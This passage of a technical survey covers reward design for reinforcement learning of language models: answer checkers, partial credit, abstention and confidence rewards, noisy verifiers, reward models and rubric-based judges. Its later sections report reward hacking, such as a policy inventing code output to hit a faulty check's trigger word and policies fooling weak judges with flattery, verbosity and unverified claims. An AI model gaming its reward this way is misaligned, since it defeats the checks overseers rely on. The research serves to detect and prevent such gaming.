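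Harder mathematics needs a more tolerant rule. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give an example in which a text comparison rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the reference is written as (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. Such errors are common. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a set of answers that earlier researchers had labelled incorrect and removed 16.4% of them as probably correct. In some cases the reference listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the matching program had missed an equivalent form.

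*DAPO* (2025) avoids most of the difficulty by rewriting questions so that every reference answer in its 17,000 problems is an integer. For example, if the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the rewritten question asks for a + b + c. A wrong answer can occasionally match the reference, since (1 + √5)/2 and (2 + √3)/3 both become 8.

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced a code checker that required exact outputs with one that ignores differences in spacing, converts between lists and tuples, and allows small rounding errors. They estimate that the new checker is about 25% more accurate, and test results improved faster when they trained with it. The test results are the better evidence, because the accuracy estimate is partly based on the new checker giving higher scores, which an overly lenient checker would also do.

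Most of these programs return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while DAPO returns 1 and −1. Group normalisation makes the two schemes equivalent when there is no other reward, but the choice matters when some responses can earn a third value.

### All-or-nothing reward and partial credit

A reward based on unit tests can be all-or, nothing, where a program earns 0 unless it passes every test, or it can be the fraction of tests passed. A program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0 under the first definition and 0.9 under the second. If no program in a group of eight passes every test, the all-or-nothing reward is 0 for all of them and can't distinguish between them. The fraction still gives a higher reward to a program that passes nine tests than to one that passes two.

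However, the fraction can favour a program that is reliably wrong. Suppose the policy can write a simple program that always fails one test, or a more ambitious one that passes all ten with probability 0.8 and otherwise crashes. The fraction gives them average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, so training favours the simple program. The all-or-nothing reward gives them 0 and 0.8, so it favours the ambitious one. The fraction also weights every test equally, so if nine tests use ordinary inputs and one uses an empty list, ignoring empty lists lowers the reward by only 0.1.

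If one test is wrong, no correct program can earn any reward under the all-or-nothing rule. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, every correct program's reward falls by the same 0.1, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes most of that loss.

Plesner and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as the reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems with three tests each. At its best, the model averaged 0.90 on validation problems but passed all three tests in a single attempt only about 81% of the time. Li and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward on harder competition problems. Neither group compared the two rewards on the same task.

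An all-or-nothing reward is the better default when the policy already solves a reasonable share of the problems, because it measures what the user wants. When full solutions are rare, half the reward could depend on the fraction of tests passed and half on passing every test. The simple program above would then earn 0.45 and the ambitious one an average of 0.8. Whichever reward is used in training, the designer should track the share of programs that pass every test.

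### Output that the program cannot grade

Responses don't always contain one readable answer, and a specification has to say what happens when they don't.

Reward programs usually treat a response with no readable answer as wrong. Plesner and colleagues instead give −0.25 to a response without a marked block of code and 0 to code that fails to run. This teaches the format even when no program works, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Early in their runs, many responses didn't finish, so some of the later improvement came from formatting, and they could not say how much. As a control, Zhu and Kang rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only for including an answer box. It did at least as well as the same model trained on entirely incorrect reference answers.

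A program that accepts any matching answer in a response would reward a policy for listing several guesses, such as 408, 418 and 428. Yu and colleagues ask for the final answer in the last box, which lets the model correct itself. A stricter program would reject any response with two different boxed answers.

A timeout can mean that the submitted program is too slow or that the grading machine is busy. A slow program is the policy's mistake and should earn 0. A timeout caused by a busy machine isn't evidence about the response, so the system should run the test again, or leave the response out if the test keeps timing out.

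A missing end-of-text token is a particular problem for learned reward models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) explains that such a model learns to score only the position of that token, so its score for a response without one is undefined. The EOS trick assigns such a response −1 instead. This constant has to suit the reward model's scale. One finished summary in the paper scores −3.4, so a policy would get a higher reward by never finishing than by writing it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a much larger penalty, such as −10.

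A program that reads an answer box doesn't have this problem, but it can fail to penalize rambling after the answer. If a policy writes 408 in the box, rambles until it reaches the length limit, and still gets a reward of 1, the reward doesn't train it to stop.

### Responses that reach the length limit

A response may also reach the length limit before it gives an answer. Scoring it as wrong is simple, but penalises sound reasoning that needed more tokens. The alternative is masking (also called overlong filtering), which leaves the response out of the policy update.

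In *DAPO*'s experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, masking raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 30% to 36%. A graded penalty, added after one other change, raised it from 38% to 41%. The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens, then falls steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *DAPO* added its changes one after another, so the gains might differ if the changes were made in another order.

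*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares masking with penalties at each stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model and shows that the better choice depends on the limit.

| Length limit (tokens) | Better choice on mathematics |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Masking, by a clear margin |
| 16,000 | Masking, by a smaller margin |
| 24,000 | Almost no difference |
| 32,000 | Penalising |

At the lowest limit, about 30% of responses were too long at the start, and penalising them all added a lot of noise. *Part I* also found clear benefits from masking at 8,000 tokens. At the highest limit, penalising gave 71.4% on the 2024 AIME against 70.2% for masking, and 48.0% against 45.1% on a set of coding problems. With a higher limit, the responses that masking removed were mostly unproductive, such as those that repeated themselves without ending, and the penalty is needed to train the policy out of producing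 them.

Li and colleagues therefore mask only a random share of the responses that reach the length limit, have not given a wrong answer and do not end by repeating their previous 128 tokens. Masking every long response made performance rise quickly and then fall, while performance was more stable and ended higher with selective masking. In their formula, a masked response's reward still counts towards the group mean. If three of eight responses are correct, two are wrong and three reach the limit and are masked with a reward of 0, the baseline is 0.375. It would be 0.6 without the masked responses. A specification should make clear whether the mean includes them.

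A program can also give partial credit when one prompt contains several questions. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), four responses to a three-question prompt answer zero, one, two and one questions correctly before they reach the length limit. Their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Because these rewards differ, the group still provides a training signal, which masking every unfinished response would discard.

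### When "I don't know" should pay

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. A policy with probability p of being right expects p − c(1 − p) from answering, which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Answer only if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a cost of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

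The first row describes ordinary correctness rewards, under which any guess with some chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves this for any grader that gives only 0 or 1 and never rewards abstention, and argues that such grading encourages models to bluff. Of the influential benchmarks it reviews, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

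A penalty for wrong answers also provides a signal in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. A correctness reward gives all these responses 0, but with a penalty of c = 1, the abstentions have a higher advantage than the wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this reward and reports that abstention becomes steadily more common in such groups. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining instead and reports that this effectively controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

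The policy may learn to abstain on every prompt. On a hard prompt where it is right with probability 0.1, a group of eight contains no correct answer 43% of the time, and in those groups only abstaining gets a positive advantage. The policy may stop attempting answers before it has learned to solve the problem. *KARL* (2026) reports this collapse with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal and learning stops. The threshold formula uses the policy's current probability of success, which more training might have raised.

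Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the threshold. In a group with only two kinds of outcome, the division removes c altogether, so c = 100 has the same effect as c = 0.1. With groups of two, training favours answering whenever p exceeds 0.5, for any positive c. Larger groups more often contain all three outcomes, which brings the threshold closer to the formula's. A designer who has chosen c carefully should subtract the mean without dividing.

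*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 both for a correct answer and for stated uncertainty. Under this reward alone, always abstaining would be optimal, so the KL penalty has to prevent it. Suppose β = 0.25 and the reference model gives the correct answer "408", the wrong answer "418" and "I don't know" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best policy gives them 0.71, 0.01 and 0.28, because correct answers and abstentions keep their original ratio. On a harder prompt, where the reference probabilities are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the best policy answers correctly with probability 0.32 and abstains with probability 0.64.

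After training with this reward, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. It abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrong, and with a moderate KL penalty it kept the base model's accuracy. The reward works well only if the starting model already expresses some uncertainty and β is well chosen.

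### Rewarding honest confidence

A policy can also state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a squared-error term, known as the Brier score, to the correctness reward. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

r = z − (q − z)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the average squared error is

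p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so the policy maximizes its average reward by stating its true probability of being right. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average reward is 0.49 if the policy states 70% confidence, 0.40 if it states 100%, and 0.45 if it states 50%. Absolute error would reward the policy for overstating its confidence whenever p is above one half, because the average error is then lowest at q = 1.

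The correctness term is necessary too. With the squared error alone, the policy could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. With both terms, a policy that states its true probability p of being correct earns p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always earns more. This can fail if the squared error has a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, an answer that is right 30% of the time earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong.

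Damani and colleagues found that training on correctness alone tends to make stated confidence less reliable. Their combined reward improved both accuracy and calibration. The proof is about average rewards, so here too it is safer not to divide by the group's standard deviation.

### Random errors in the check

A check can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse errors that strike at random. The deciding quantity is

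J = (share of correct responses accepted) − (share of wrong responses accepted)

which is also the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses. A check that accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. In their model, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect check, only more slowly. At J = 0 it makes no progress, and below 0 it makes the policy worse. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the predicted reversal.

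Training budgets are limited in practice. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added both kinds of error while training small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, and the gap in accuracy persisted even with many more responses per prompt.

The effect of random errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. For each prompt, Plesner and colleagues reversed every test result for all the responses with a given probability. This reverses all the advantages in that group, so at a rate of 20% the average update keeps 60% of its strength. Performance stayed within one percentage point of clean training up to a rate of 20% and within about two at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. Results varied between runs with different random seeds, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. Errors applied to individual responses were more harmful. At a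 rate of 10%, they led to a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 for reversing whole groups and 0.884 for clean training.

### Errors that repeat

A wrong reference answer causes the same error in the reward every time the prompt appears. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, argued that training tolerates randomly reversing up to 40% of rewards. Zhu and Kang object that random reversals are a poor model of errors in a fixed answer key. After removing correct answers from the supposedly incorrect data, they trained a model on 12,769 problems with wrong references. The model was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on clean data. When half the references were wrong, several improved algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO.

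Errors also occur naturally in training data. Of 600 database queries from a popular training set, 372 needed correction, and training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5–12% across five models.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong references by whether the policy can produce them. If the reference for 17 × 24 is 418, training reinforces a common slip. If it is a number the policy never writes, every response gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Wrong references that the policy rarely matches may still do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as references, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that a single chance match in their groups of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9.

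Egashira and colleagues studied repeated errors in the program that computes the reward. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, at a difficulty where training with a perfect check raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Then they added one fault at a time to the check.

| Fault in the check | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
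| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Policies can often learn to avoid false negatives. When the check rejected English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. A false positive gives the policy no such incentive to improve. By about step 50, the tolerant check accepted nearly every wrong answer, so the groups no longer provided a training signal. A 10% tolerance on 17 × 24 would accept any number between about 367 and 449, so an estimate of 20 × 20 = 400 would pass.

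A response that opens with the trigger word "Certainly!" can still contain sound arithmetic. To include the other trigger word, "python", the model wrote code and then invented its output, so training reinforced a bad method. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. For example, a tolerance on only one side of the right answer accepts fewer wrong answers than a symmetric one but led to worse results.

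Using a perfect check every ten steps largely repaired the runs that had stalled, but the collapsing run needed one every two steps.

These results favour a check that is lenient about form and strict about value. For 17 × 24, it should accept "408.0" and reject "407". If the check's author is unsure whether to accept an unusual form, rejecting it is usually safer, provided the policy can express the same answer in a form the program accepts. If the check rejects every answer to a class of prompts, the policy learns nothing from those prompts.

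## Rewards given by a model

A program can check that an answer equals 408, but not whether medical advice is complete or a summary is clear. For tasks like these, a designer can train a reward model on people's choices between responses, or write a rubric and prompt a language model judge to apply it. Either way, a neural network's mistakes become part of the reward, and the policy may learn to exploit them.

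### Learning a reward from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive strength p and predicts that annotators prefer the first of two responses with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Setting p = exp(r), where r is the reward, gives the earlier formula, in which a response whose reward is 1 higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being preferred.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators chose y_c and rejected y_r, the loss is

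L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point lower. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude equal to the probability that the reward model assigns to the rejected response being better. This magnitude is 0.73 when the chosen response scores 1 point lower and 0.05 when it scores 3 points higher.

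Lambert describes the usual reward model, a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The program joins the prompt and the response and runs them through the language model, which computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The extra layer turns the last token's hidden state into the reward. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. When a program pads short responses to process several at once, it must use the hidden state of the last real token, not of the padding.

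The hidden state of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 numbers, according to Liu, Shi and Sun, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training only those weights would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states, but in practice training changes the rest of the network too.

Comparisons that share a prompt are correlated. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Shuffling these pairs into the dataset separately made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI averaged the loss over all pairs from a prompt. Lambert writes that most developers make only one pass through the data, also to avoid overfitting.

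Some variants of the loss use more of what annotators report. The loss for Llama 2's reward model included a margin for strong preferences. With a margin of 3, for example, the chosen response's reward must be 3 higher than the rejected one's before the loss falls to 0.69. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements. Another variant, the Plackett–Luce model, treats a complete ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of the rest, and so on. For three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it gives the order from highest to lowest reward a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

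### What a single score leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one true score for all annotators and that their choices differ only through random noise. Suppose instead that 60% of annotators always prefer a bare "408" and 40% always prefer a worked explanation. The best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. It would be the same if every annotator chose the bare answer 60% of the time, so we can't tell from the rewards whether annotators are divided or all share a weak preference.

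Training can then make a model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. If the reference model writes the two kinds of answer equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 gives the bare answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives the bare answer 98% of the time, so the 40% who wanted an explanation almost never get one.

If everyone prefers "408" to "418", the reward model's loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the data don't limit how large the gap can get. Its size then depends partly on how long the reward model was trained.

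Preferences can also be cyclic. If three annotators rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for each of these preferences, when the true figure is 67%.

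The result also depends on which pairs the annotators saw. If nobody compared C with A, the fit would put A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It would then predict that annotators choose A over C 80% of the time, although two of the three prefer C. A judge that compares responses directly can record such a cycle, but the training algorithm still needs one number per response.

### Scoring a response against a rubric

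A rubric replaces one overall judgement with several narrower ones. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, gives each criterion a positive or negative weight. If v_j is 1 when the judge finds that the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, the score is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j v_j / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a user reports chest pain. The rubric gives +5 for telling the user to call emergency services, +3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −4 for stating a wrong dose of aspirin. A response that tells the user to call emergency services but states a wrong dose, and doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted, scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

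| Criteria met | Points | HealthBench score | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency advice and question | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency advice only | 5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Emergency advice and wrong dose | 1 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Wrong dose only | −4 | −0.5 | 0 |

The last column uses a formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). It also gives points for avoiding each negative criterion and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For any one prompt, this only shifts and rescales the HealthBench score, so the two formulas give the same advantages under group normalisation. But if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, large negative weights shrink the updates for that prompt under this formula. An empty response also earns 0.333 under this formula and 0 under HealthBench's,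 which matters when a designer sets a cut-off score.

### Choosing the criteria

Some rubrics apply the same criteria to every prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, developed one to train a model to rewrite search queries. Its four criteria, such as keeping the names and dates in the question, came from experts' explanations of the grades they gave about 100 rewrites. Before training, the researchers checked the judge model's scores against the experts' grades. Combined with a measure of search results, the rubric gave differing rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a hit-or-miss reward.

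General criteria take little expert time, but they can't contain the facts that a particular answer needs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, compared general and prompt-specific criteria for a shopping assistant. The share of replies that reached a quality threshold was 47.8% with general criteria, 65.0% with prompt-specific criteria and 63.4% with both. The prompt-specific criteria had side effects, such as duplicate recommendations, and adding the general criteria largely removed these problems. Using both therefore seems sensible, even though slightly fewer replies reached the threshold than with prompt-specific criteria alone.

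A prompt-specific criterion should state the fact that the judge has to look for. A judge can check "The final answer is 408" just by reading the response, but has to do the multiplication itself to check "The final answer is correct". Zhang and colleagues measured how well four judges agreed with a reference judge on each kind of criterion, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.72 for criteria that stated the required content and 0.61 for criteria that left it to the judge. The 0.61 average comes from only 59 judgements, but all four judges had higher agreement on the criteria that stated the content.

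Verdicts can be yes or no, or grades on a scale. Yu and colleagues allow partial credit of 0.5, and Bansal and colleagues use 0, 1 and 2. Scales distinguish between more responses, but judges apply them less reliably. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents an open-source grading tool, reports that judges tend to choose the ends of a scale and suggests coarser scales as a partial remedy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three inexpensive language models matched human labels on 70% to 80% of yes-or-no criteria. On graded criteria for learners' essays, they matched the exact human grade only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the other raters' average 51% of the time.

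Counting only exact matches between the judges' grades and people's grades exaggerates the problem for training, because the judges mostly graded lower than people did, and a constant shift disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. Still, splitting a graded criterion into two or three yes-or-no criteria is usually safer.

A weighted sum also lets a response make up for a serious error. In the chest-pain example, good advice about emergency services outweighs the wrong dose. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, avoid this with a veto, which cancels all other credit when a serious mistake is confirmed. Yu and colleagues set the reward to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. A veto makes the judge's errors more harmful, because one false alarm removes the whole reward. If every response in a group triggers the veto, the group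 gives no signal. A veto is best kept for mistakes that are both unacceptable and easy to recognise.

Negative criteria need careful wording. If the criterion is "states a wrong dose of aspirin", "met" means the response is bad, so a judge that instead answers whether the response is good will give the opposite verdict. Tian and colleagues remove this ambiguity by phrasing such criteria as mistakes to avoid, so that "met" is always good. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, reports that training on negated rubrics reduced a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less damage.

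### Configuring the judge

A judge can receive one criterion per call or several. Rao and Callison-Burch use one per call as their main setting because of halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the verdicts on others, but their main conclusions were the same when the judges received the whole rubric at once. In tests on HealthBench, Claude Opus 4.6 graded three criteria per call at low reasoning effort and one per call at medium effort. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 95.5% of criteria, and grading one per call used about 2.7 times as many tokens. Grading in small batches therefore seems a reasonable way to save tokens in training, with one-per-call grading as a check on a sample.

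Dedicated classifiers may be cheaper still. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. One, Jev, graded about 5,000 pairs of a response and a criterion for $0.063, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. These results cover only grading, and nobody has yet shown what happens when a policy trains against a decision model.

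Whether a judge should be given a reference answer depends on its task. A judge may need one to decide whether a paraphrase means the same thing, but providing it carries the risk that led Yu and colleagues to hide references from their answer extractor. To measure that risk, they constructed four kinds of bad response and recorded how often their grader accepted them, first when given only the necessary information and then when given everything.

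| Response | False credit, limited information | False credit, everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 22.4% |

On ordinary responses, accuracy was 95.0% and 94.6%, so a standard accuracy test would hardly have shown the difference.

Reference answers are more clearly useful for writing the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them. A good compromise is to put the necessary facts into the criteria and show the judge only the criteria and the response. Tian and colleagues do this even for questions about images, so their judge never sees the image.

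### Writing prompts and rubrics together

When a prompt is too vague for a precise rubric, Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should rewrite the prompt as well as the criteria. One of their examples is the question of what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple rewrite narrowed this to the upper limit in a named 2018 guideline. All six criteria for the new prompt tested whether the response reproduced or attributed details that the policy could not verify. Four sampled responses failed all six, which left no training signal.

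QUBRIC takes facts that several stronger models included in their answers and builds a realistic situation in which one or two of those facts are the core of the correct answer. For example, a question about testosterone became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a specific test result. Of the 13 criteria for the new version, 10 separated the sampled responses, including one about ruling out natural causes.

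QUBRIC then generates criteria by comparing a stronger model's response with the policy's own, so the rubric targets what the policy currently lacks. Finally, it keeps only prompts that the starting policy passes between 20% and 50% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 of these prompts. Its score on Arena-Hard's difficult requests rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original prompts lowered it to 68.6. The score was also lower without the facts from stronger models (73.6), without the comparison of responses (71.1) and without the difficulty filter (69.7). Strict compliance with formatting instructions fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.3.

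The gains also extended to legal, moral and narrative reasoning, where the average rose from 56.4 to 62.7 in single runs. The main risk is that rewritten prompts no longer resemble what users ask. A designer who uses this method should keep some original prompts for evaluation.

### How accurate the judge needs to be

The obvious way to choose a judge is to measure how often its verdicts agree with those of a better judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether this agreement predicts the quality of the trained policy. They screened 52 language models as judges on HealthBench and selected 12 to use in training. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical tasks, and also trained the largest on legal and financial tasks from PRBench, which has rubrics written by experts.

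Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as references. Each verifier's judgments on a fixed set of responses were compared with theirs, and the references later scored the trained policies on other tasks. The references agreed with one another on 84% to 91% of criteria. The table shows average agreement with the references and final scores on difficult HealthBench tasks for some of the verifiers.

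| Training verifier | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

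Agreement with the references did not reliably identify the best verifier. GPT-OSS 20B agreed more often than Gemma 4 26B but produced worse policies at every size. Qwen3 8B had moderate agreement, yet every policy trained with it ended below its starting score, and Plesner and colleagues could not establish why. LFM2 24B's agreement was close to chance on yes-or-no verdicts, but it still helped the largest policy. It harmed the smaller ones, and the 1.7-billion-parameter policy ended up writing responses of about one token.

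One likely reason is that agreement counts every error equally, while GRPO uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. If a judge wrongly credits the same criterion in all eight responses, the error cancels out, but the same error in only one response changes all eight advantages. Agreement also doesn't account for the criteria's weights or measure how accurately the judge grades the new kinds of response that appear during training.

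Agreement still accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of verifier when the Qwen3 8B verifier was left out. No measure of agreement accounted for more than about 10% among the runs of the 8-billion-parameter policy with that verifier included. Agreement is therefore more useful for excluding very poor judges than for ranking plausible ones.

The differences in cost were enormous. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks once cost the following amounts.

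| Verifier | Cost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $0.08 |

A 100-step training run needs about 96,000 grades. At these prices, they would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B. Gemma costs less mainly because its tokens are cheaper, since Opus used only 3.9 times as many tokens. A team with its own hardware could do the same grading with Gemma in about 14 hours on one H100 GPU.

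For the 8-billion-parameter policy, Gemma 4 26B came within 1.0 percentage point of the best verifier on average and cost 98.8% less than the references. Choosing the cheapest verifier with at least 80% agreement saved 99.7% but widened the average gap to 2.7 points. That average includes a 6.2-point gap on the full mix of HealthBench tasks, where this choice delivered only 46% of the possible improvement.

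Fewer of the verifiers improved smaller policies. On the same mix of tasks, only three of the eleven verifiers with completed runs raised the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and seven lowered it.

Plesner and colleagues caution that they tested only one family of policies, up to 8 billion parameters, with one GRPO configuration and no controlled repeats with different random seeds. They chose Gemma 4 26B as the judge after seeing how its policies performed, so someone starting a new project can't assume they could pick an equally good judge in advance. They never trained a policy with one of the expensive references, and those references are also language models, not ground truth. The savings apply only to grading, not to the whole cost of training.

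They also didn't test for reward hacking. On the legal and financial tasks, responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. It is unclear whether the extra text was useful.

### How policies exploit a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested directly whether a policy exploits its judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three frontier models unanimously marked as unmet.

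With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The policy was increasingly learning to write responses that the weak judge would accept instead of responses that meet the rubric.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, so it would have passed an 80% agreement threshold. The two papers are less contradictory than they seem, because a weak judge may be good enough for a short run but harmful in a longer one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge reached 0.293 at step 200, 2.3 points below the final score with the strong judge, but lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

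The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge inferred something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Splitting compound criteria and telling the judge to credit only explicit statements should therefore help with any judge.

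Better grading doesn't fix a rubric that leaves something out. In *Checking the Checkers*, models that compared whole responses without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had improved completeness but reduced factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Most criteria rewarded responses for including certain content, so adding claims could raise the score, and few criteria penalised errors in those claims. Plesner and colleagues could not have detected such a decline, because they scored their trained policies with the same kind of rubric.

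*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity as other common exploits. A standard way to detect them is to grade the same responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the two scores every 20 steps and treats a widening gap as the warning sign. A judge that is always generous by the same amount would produce a constant gap.

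A second judge can catch only the errors that it doesn't share with the first. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. *Checking the Checkers* also describes policies that fooled both the reasoning model that trained them and the stronger judge meant to evaluate them. People should therefore read some of the highest-scoring responses, however many models have approved them.

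### Comparing the sources

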